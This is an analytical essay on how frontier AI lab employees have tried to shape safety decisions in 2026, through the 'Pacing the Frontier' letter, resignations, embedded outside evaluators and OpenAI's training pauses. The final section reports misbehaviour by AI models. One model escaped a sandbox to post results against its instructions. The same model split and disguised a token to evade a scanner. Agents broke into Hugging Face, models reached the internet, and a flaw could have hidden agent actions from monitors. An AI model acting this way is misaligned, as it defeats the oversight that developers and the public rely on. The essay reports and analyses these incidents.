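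The companies did not refuse together. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, almost as soon as the letter appeared. Altman said the terms ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Critics doubted that the wording would stop anything the government considered legal, and OpenAI tightened the section on surveillance a few days later. In April The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the government use its models in classified work for any lawful purpose. The agreement reportedly included language against the two uses the signers feared, but gave Google no veto over the government's lawful decisions.

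The signers did not get a joint refusal, but both companies felt a need to address the two uses in writing. The letter may have contributed to that. However, Anthropic's dispute had already made limits on those uses the obvious public test of any agreement, and OpenAI's leaders would have faced questions about them even if none of their staff had signed.

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest letter from frontier lab staff, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. It says that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. It adds that society might need to slow development to gain time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once.

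The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not say what the tools should be, when anyone should use them, or how slow development should be. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

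The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports 1,134 signatories on the first day. Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development* that the count had reached 1,324 by 2 August. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, put it at 1,386 including herself, in a post that thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes. More than four-fifths of the 1,386 had signed by the first day, and the organisers had been circulating the text privately before that.

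akrolsmir (2026) saved the first day's list of signers on GitHub under the title *Pacing the Frontier*. It includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of the signers (267) withheld their names, although Anthropic publicly supported the statement and its chief executive had signed it.

Many of the best-known signers lead capabilities work:

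- Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer
- Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer
- Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI
- John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines

The list also includes the people in charge of OpenAI's pretraining systems and pretraining data, and several who work on its reinforcement learning. But it has many safety researchers too, along with recruiters and sales staff. Most of the rest appear only as "Member of Technical Staff" or with no title, so the share of signers who were capabilities staff can't be determined from the list. Safety staff seem to have done much of the work inside OpenAI. One commenter in thezvi described Wang, Korbak and Balesni as central to the effort.

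Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said the world would at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google made only a general statement about developing AI safely. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment. Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, now part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing from the signers' employers.

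### How large a share of staff signed

On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask compared the number of signers with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces his figures.

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
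| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

LinkedIn gives only a rough headcount, because some people have outdated profiles and others have none. The signers may also include Google employees outside DeepMind. Still, any error is unlikely to be big enough to change the general picture.

Wang estimated that the signers were 8 to 10% of all frontier lab employees, and said that she was "guesstimating". That would be right if the labs employed about 14,000 to 17,000 people. Trask's three companies alone employ more than 26,000, so even if all 1,386 signers worked there, they would be only 5.3% of the staff. Wang's guess could be about right for researchers and engineers alone, but nobody has published a count of them.

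The three dismissed researchers say that nearly 400 OpenAI employees eventually signed. That is just under 4% of the company by Trask's figure, whereas 97% of staff signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. Nearly all of OpenAI's current staff joined after that letter. The company had 770 employees at the time and 1,700 a year later, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Even if all 770 had stayed, they would make up about 7% of OpenAI today.

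Comparing the 4% who signed in 2026 with the 97% who signed at OpenAI in 2023 makes support for pacing look weaker than it is. In 2023 everyone at OpenAI faced the same crisis over one weekend, colleagues pressed them to sign, and many had a share sale at stake. In 2026 an employee could ignore the petition without anybody noticing. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, since far more than 4% of the famous names signed. Engineers who did not sign may have fully agreed with the petition or never seen it.

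The more important difference is that the 2023 signers, unlike those of 2026, said they might leave. Four hundred people could delay a training run by threatening to stop work, but a letter asking Washington for help does OpenAI no harm, however many people sign it.

### What signing committed anyone to

The signers did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one, with third-party support when the time came.

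The signers held very different opinions. Leo Gao of OpenAI feared an "intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps building better AI like a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Joshua Achiam said he did not know what form the tools should take, and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. A signature is therefore evidence of very little beyond wanting the option to slow down.

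The petition was also easy for leaders to support, because no lab had to give a safety team more chips, postpone a model or publish anything. On 4 June, almost eight weeks earlier, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause, so the petition did not change its position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language. OpenAI also signed an open letter from AI companies, dated four days before the petition, in defence of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The two positions are compatible, but once a lab has released a model's weights, governments can do little to control how people use them.

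Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a related complaint that the phrase "emerging risks" was ambiguous. The public could take it to mean models that sometimes escape from tests, while signers could mean AI that replaces humanity. He was also unimpressed by the request for time to develop security measures, because he doubts that these could constrain a machine much smarter than its makers. Zvi Mowshowitz would have gone further himself, but he defends the vagueness because he thought a blunter letter would have attracted fewer and less senior signers.

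### Why the signers went to the government

There is a good argument that staff who want slower progress should address governments, because their employers may be unable to slow down safely alone. Axios called the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there are two labs, and 4 is the best outcome for one of them and 1 the worst:

| | Rival slows down | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| This lab slows down | 3 | 1 |
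| This lab carries on | 4 | 2 |

This lab does better by carrying on whether the rival slows down (4 instead of 3) or carries on (2 instead of 1). The rival reasons the same way, so both carry on and get 2, though both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing down together. If carrying on brought a penalty of more than 1 point, slowing down would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Somebody has to be able to detect that a lab has carried on and penalize it. The tools the signers asked for would presumably have to do both.

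The labs might struggle to build such a system by themselves. Two people with knowledge of the matter told The New York Times, in an article carried by The Irish Times, that the companies feared an agreement to slow down might break antitrust law. A government could permit such an agreement, and would also have to deal with Chinese developers, over whom American staff have no influence. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who opposes stopping AI development, said this was the first such letter he found reasonable, because it asked the government for something the labs could not do on their own.

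Researchers, and not only governments, could penalize a lab that races ahead while its rivals slow down. If enough researchers at every lab pledged to stop work if their own employer did this, leaders would have the same reason to hold back. Staff are unusually well placed to make that threat, and they would often be the first to know if their lab was cheating. The pledge would be much riskier than signing a petition, and it would probably need the support of capabilities staff.

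The prisoner's dilemma also applies to only some of a lab's decisions. It helps explain why OpenAI would hesitate to develop models more slowly than Anthropic for a year, but not why a lab would be unable to check its sandboxes or run its monitors on internal tests. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, so a lab can evidently stop some work without waiting for its rivals when the reason is serious enough. The signers were sensible to ask the government for help, but they could also have asked each employer for a few specific precautions that it could take the next day.

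The leaders' signatures cast some doubt on the idea that worried staff make labs safer by persuading the people in charge. Pachocki and Chen direct OpenAI's research, and Amodei runs Anthropic. In the five-step chain, a concern has to reach someone with authority, but here several people with authority already shared it and thought competition left them little room to act on it. An engineer who warns such a leader that AI is dangerous may be telling him what he already believes. She could do more by finding a precaution that requires little sacrifice, or by making it harder for the lab to carry on.

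### What followed the petition

Altman talked about pacing in a podcast released on the day of the petition, and the next day he told reporters he had discussed the need for it with White House officials. By mid-September he had told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, and Amodei had published an essay calling for slower progress. The Wall Street Journal reports that the leaders endorsed pacing after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned in September, though both companies had backed the general idea in July.

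The petition probably made these statements easier. Schulman wrote that he had signed because it would create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. An opinion is common knowledge in a group when its members all hold it, know that the others hold it, and know that the others know this too. An engineer at OpenAI who had worried privately could now read the names of several hundred colleagues who shared at least part of her concern and approach them about something more specific, which would make a joint objection easier to organise. But the break-in at Hugging Face, faster progress and the fear of regulation also pushed leaders towards such statements that summer, and none of the statements shows that the petition changed a decision about a particular model.

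### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff wants to use employees' leverage more directly. It began as an unofficial side project, according to The Irish Times. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it on 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon's resignation. The coalition aims to win "stronger safeguards" and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin said many people at AI companies were wondering whether to leave, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

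Pressing a company to keep its own safety commitments is closer to a union's approach than to a petition's. The commitments give staff a specific demand and a way to tell whether leaders have met it. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* had neither. A group that spans several labs could also take a demand that succeeded at one lab to the others, and reassure each lab's staff that their rivals' employees were asking for the same thing.

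The coalition was recruiting among employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google who were already discussing Coxon's warning in office channels and encrypted chats and at private dinners. Six people told The New York Times that some staff were urging executives to pause. Some employees joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, which is a reason to doubt that another letter would add much and to try a different method.

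OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang a few weeks later showed how exposed its potential members were. Mishkin responded by telling staff at every lab to think carefully about what they worked on, because a company could fire them at any time and break its promises about how it would use their research. She suggested that they pace themselves: "Take a long lunch, call your mom, call me!" Although she was joking, researchers can set their lab back by working more slowly, without resigning or breaking a confidence, but they would have to slow down a great deal to delay a frontier model.

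## Resignations and what followed them

An engineer can resign without persuading colleagues to join her. The lab loses her skill, and some of her work stops until the lab replaces her. Outsiders learn that someone with inside knowledge was worried enough to give up the job. She can also speak more freely because the lab can no longer dismiss her, though she still has to keep its trade secrets.

When an employee who worries about risk resigns, the lab has one fewer objector, and how much that matters depends on how many remain. If dozens of worried colleagues stay, she gives up almost no influence over releases by leaving, so even a small chance of influencing a regulator could make up for it. She gives up more influence over any graders and sandboxes she maintains, since her replacement may be less careful. And if the most worried employees all reason this way and leave, the lab will have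 nobody left to object.

The effect of a resignation also depends on the researcher's next job. If she joins a rival, her old lab falls slightly behind, but the field as a whole moves at about the same speed.

### Earlier departures

The most consequential exit created a new frontier lab. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to form the company in 2021, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and other founders had helped build its GPT-3 model, so capabilities staff were among those who left.

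Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safer practices to compete for staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always then take more interest in the practice. Amodei has an obvious stake in this account, but Anthropic's existence has given worried engineers elsewhere a place to go. The OpenAI staff who criticised Greg Brockman's donations could warn him about losing people to Anthropic only because the earlier group had left.

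Amodei concedes that a leading company also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic draws other labs into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices, and that even the best of those practices are inadequate. OpenAI's leaders now have one more strong competitor to cite as a reason not to slow down alone. It is therefore still unclear whether Anthropic's founders made the world safer by leaving OpenAI.

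Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who had urged a "pivot to safety", got a smaller but much clearer result when he left OpenAI in April 2024. His refusal to sign the exit agreement helped end the company's threat to cancel vested equity. He could hardly have done this while employed there, because OpenAI gave the agreement to people who were leaving.

Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, resigned the following month and joined Anthropic. According to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*, he complained that OpenAI's focus on new products had kept his team from getting the computing power the company had promised. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Altman reaffirmed the 20% pledge that August. But OpenAI had disbanded the team by then, and Altman was promising the computing power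 to safety work in general. That promise is easier to keep, since a company can count much ordinary product testing as safety work.

Two more researchers resigned with public warnings in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who had worked on safeguards at Anthropic, left to pursue poetry and warned that the world was in peril. His warning was too broad for anyone to tell whether Anthropic acted on it. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to the company's advertising strategy. BBC News reported that she feared advertising based on what people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs could manipulate them. No public evidence links her complaint to a change in OpenAI's plans.

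### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's case bears more directly on the claim about capabilities staff. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had studied mathematics, worked on pretraining for three years, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article on reporter.gr that draws on The Wall Street Journal. He announced on X on Tuesday 8 September that he had resigned. He was leaving the industry, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, so no rival gained his skills.

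Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish article, translates his posts at length. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed the risks, and that those at Anthropic had, but expected everyone else to behave irresponsibly and concluded that they had to get there first. He called this an arrogant gamble for a private company to take. He argued that anyone who tries to rush alignment research should first be extraordinarily confident that no better course exists.

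Coxon thought the break-in at Hugging Face had made an agreement between American labs more feasible, though preventing a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He urged researchers at the labs to use this opportunity to demand different conditions.

Coxon objected to the direction of the race and did not accuse Anthropic of getting a particular decision wrong. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that it would have to: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. He believed that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down,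 so Anthropic's leaders could not have met his complaint by repairing a sandbox or postponing one model.

Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. Fortune (2026) notes that sceptics see talk of extinction as a way for AI companies to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon could answer that he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but the slowdown he wanted would probably make it less valuable. Giving up the Anthropic equity is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about how dangerous AI is.

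His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and he saw no clear sign that one was coming. Hubinger works on safety and knows more about the state of alignment work than a pretraining researcher would. He said this without resigning, so a senior researcher at Anthropic evidently doesn't have to leave to speak bluntly.

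Other colleagues had privately held the same opinions. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote, according to The Irish Times. That week Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he worried AI would "kill us all". Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit lobbying for regulation, said people had kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist. The employees whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed gave a similar reason for their silence. Anthropic lost one objector when Coxon left, but his departure seems to have made it easier for several people at the labs to object in public.

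### The four days after Coxon left

Some staff at the labs asked their executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards, but the executives did not agree. Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI could pace its development, perhaps alongside several other labs, but that some labs might refuse, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Bloomberg first reported the meeting on Thursday 10 September and said only that it had taken place that week, so Altman may have spoken before Coxon resigned.

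On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He said two things had convinced him:

- Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.
- OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a coordinated swarm. Within 6 to 12 months, he feared, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

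Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, which gives researchers something to study. He argued that an extra year or two of such study could greatly reduce the danger. He used "pacing" to mean making sure that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, not halting training.

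Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law prevented such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did.

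The evaluators would report incidents, help judge the alignment of training processes as well as finished models, and verify that a lab keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators could detect a lab that secretly carries on while its rivals slow down, though they do not slow anything down by themselves.

Altman replied the same day that evaluators with "employee-like access" were "a great idea" and that OpenAI would "do the same". Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace* reproduces his post. Neither man promised to slow a particular training run.

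### Whether the resignation caused the pledge

Much of what Amodei announced in his essay was already under way before Coxon's posts, so the essay's publication four days after them is weak evidence that Coxon prompted the pledge.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| From 2025 | Anthropic builds a system of three levels of access for outside evaluators |
| 21 July to 11 August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research test embedded evaluation at OpenAI |
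| 28 July | Lab staff, with Amodei among them, ask for the tools to pace AI development |
| August | OpenAI pauses much of its model development for two weeks |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay, and Altman matches the pledge |

Anthropic's evaluator system dates from the previous year, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), and METR had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood had each sent one researcher to OpenAI, and the two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and their computers never left the premises. Both labs were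 therefore experimenting with access for outside evaluators before Coxon resigned.

Coxon left after both companies had backed the general idea of pacing in July and after OpenAI's pause in August, which CNA's *Altman tells staff OpenAI is open to slowing AI development* reported. Altman wrote on 12 September that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei's two reasons both date from the summer, and Coxon's resignation is not one of them.

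A chief executive might not admit that a resignation had influenced him. Both companies were preparing to go public, and a famous accusation that they were gambling with people's lives gave them a commercial reason to reassure investors and politicians. Four days is enough time to write an essay, but probably not enough to decide from scratch to let outsiders into a company's most sensitive systems. Coxon most likely affected when Amodei made the announcement, and perhaps how strongly he worded it.

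A month after the pledges, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. This gives some support to the idea that the leaders hurried, because the labs would have had less left to argue about if they had worked out the terms before 12 September. However, companies also bargain hard over plans they prepared long ago. An August draft of Amodei's essay would settle much of the question, but no such draft is public.

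Coxon had a more visible effect on politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to his posts by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and Representative Ro Khanna called the week's warnings from researchers "a wake-up call". Sanders already favoured AI regulation, so the posts did more to prompt his promise than to change his views.

### What the labs have done about the pledge

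Anthropic has kept much of its promise. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, though it can require narrow redactions. METR can say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

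Anthropic's staff can talk to METR as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, but they can't share customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. The restriction on architecture is awkward because researchers such as Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni fear that new architectures will make models' reasoning unreadable. METR could still notice that a model's reasoning had become harder to follow, but it might not learn about the design that caused this until after Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic's other evaluators work under stricter terms. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for instance, needs the company's approval before it publishes.

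OpenAI's version falls well short of what Altman promised. The four assessors it signed up on 16 November have short assignments with narrow subjects:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It had proposed a broader survey.
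- Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). As thezvi points out, none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the task Amodei listed first in describing the role.

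Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni recalls asking colleagues in his last week at OpenAI why outside auditors were still bargaining over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised them so much. He says nobody had a good answer. OpenAI had just dismissed both men, so they are not neutral, but the published terms support their criticism. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees.

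OpenAI also presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls it had signed in September. California sued the company the same week it announced the agreements, over the Hugging Face break-in and dozens of other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. By November, OpenAI had several stronger reasons to admit assessors than a resignation at another company.

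### Leaving compared with staying

Resignations have had few demonstrable effects on how labs train or release models. Kokotajlo's resignation changed OpenAI's contracts, and the departure of Anthropic's founders changed the whole industry, for better or worse. Coxon's resignation led other researchers to speak publicly and may have brought Amodei's pledge forward. There is no public evidence that any of these departures caused a lab to stop a training run or hold back a model.

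Staff who stayed have influenced more decisions than those who resigned. Google employees got the company to leave Project Maven, OpenAI employees got Altman reinstated, and Brockman withheld his second donation after colleagues complained. None of these decisions was about training or releasing a model either. Researchers did help establish the rule that graders should not read a model's reasoning, which directly affects training, but the labs have broken it several times.

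The prospect of people leaving helped bring about Altman's reinstatement and probably Brockman's retreat. Threats by many people to leave have so far moved leaders more than one person's departure, because leaders can still prevent a threatened loss. Once Coxon had left, Anthropic could no longer keep him by changing a decision.

Embedded evaluators give worried staff a new reason to stay. A pretraining engineer at Anthropic can now tell METR that something in a training run worries her, as long as she leaves out the architecture, and METR can publish its conclusions without the company's permission. If she resigned, she could describe only what she had seen before she left. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

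## OpenAI's training pauses and shelved model in 2026

No resignation is publicly known to have stopped a training run. But OpenAI stopped several runs in 2026 and held back a model it had planned to release in October. These decisions were costly and directly concerned training and release, so they are a better test than a cancelled donation of whether risk-aware staff make labs' decisions safer.

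| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed 20 July | Employees' use of a model that works alone for long periods | The model got around security restrictions |
| 7 August | Internal work on Astra that missed stricter security requirements | Tests could not rule out "critical" hacking ability |
| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run for longer | The break-in at Hugging Face and Astra's test results |
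| 20 September | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models with tools | A research model reached the internet |
| Reported 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

### The long-running model

In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model designed to work unsupervised for very long periods had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some employees were using the model under monitoring, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the test's public instructions asked for results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted the results to GitHub.

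In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them later so that the scanner never detected the whole token.

OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and built a monitor that examines a whole session instead of one action at a time. Limited access resumed several weeks before 20 July. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be minor.

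Only employees were using the model, so the evidence must have come from staff or the monitors they ran. OpenAI does not say who asked for the pause. Getting it approved probably didn't take much persuasion, since the model had visibly broken its restrictions and no customer was waiting for it.

The rest of the company did not apply the lesson in time. During May and June, OpenAI also began training the internal research model that later drove the break-in at Hugging Face. Going by OpenAI's dates, the long-running model was probably back in use with its new monitor when the break-in happened. The break-in occurred during tests that nobody was monitoring in the same way.

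### Astra and the August pauses

OpenAI had begun slowing its research before its formal announcement. In the first week of August, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next model. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra was not involved in the break-in at Hugging Face.

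OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development at this level, so an executive who wanted to continue would have had to ignore a published rule. Doing so might also have violated California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The employees who tested Astra supplied the evidence, but the people who drafted the rule may have influenced the decision more than anyone who objected that August did. OpenAI also had a political reason to be careful, because the Trump administration was working out how to evaluate models before release. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

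The break-in led to the larger pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It examined each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while engineers strengthened the sandboxes and extended the monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer.

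OpenAI wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts put the computing cost of investigating the break-in alone at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That estimate excludes the cost of delaying a release. By 18 August, OpenAI was running smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and some other research and work on customer products continued. But a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

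The pause delayed Astra, and OpenAI used the time to repair known faults. The pause also led to a new 30-minute rule for severe alerts, which applies to research teams as well as to safety and security teams. Some capabilities staff therefore now have a duty to stop runs that they could previously only have argued against.

On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. But OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient for release, 25 days after first announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level. Some small experimental runs were still on hold.

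OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra was safer in some respects than its predecessor. It gave models the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation behind the break-in, along with bait that let them attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol took the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI credits several long-running alignment projects for Astra's behaviour, so the pause can't explain all of the improvement. A test modelled on one past incident may also miss other kinds of attack.

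### Pressure from staff in August

Sam Altman explained the pause on X, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Outsiders suspected that he also had to think about keeping his researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that even more of them would have left without a pause.

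Several senior people had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, chief futurist; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Most had worked on safety, but Axios does not report that any of them left over a refusal to pause. Freedman's argument is plausible because OpenAI depends on scarce researchers, but he named nobody who had threatened to resign.

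Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the break-in had changed how the labs thought about scaling safely. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, said OpenAI's researchers were worried because the problem was "more long-term and widespread" than they had first thought. Neither account describes OpenAI's leaders refusing a demand and later accepting it.

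OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. A delayed flagship model could have hurt the sale, but another break-in could have hurt it more. Anthropic had announced a few days earlier that it saw no need to pause, so OpenAI was not simply matching its closest rival.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The August repairs were incomplete. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and suspended both training and internal use of its most capable models. The August pause had not covered internal use. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

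During those 11 days OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research systems. The agents found software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents OpenAI had tried to isolate them from. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. OpenAI fixed the problems and blocked internet access before it resumed training. This pause is the most clearly justified decision in the table, because it led OpenAI to find and close escape routes that the August work had missed.

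OpenAI's repairs still need outside checking. METR and Redwood Research, which tested its safeguards during the summer, announced on 22 October that they had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

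The September pause had an obvious trigger, and OpenAI also had legal and political reasons to act. The Associated Press connected the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. The company eventually warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Since any of them might complain, a lawyer concerned about liability could have recommended the pause as easily as an engineer concerned about safety.

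OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the first Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it stayed within those limits. Releasing a successor that did worse in this respect would have been hard to defend, particularly just after another escape.

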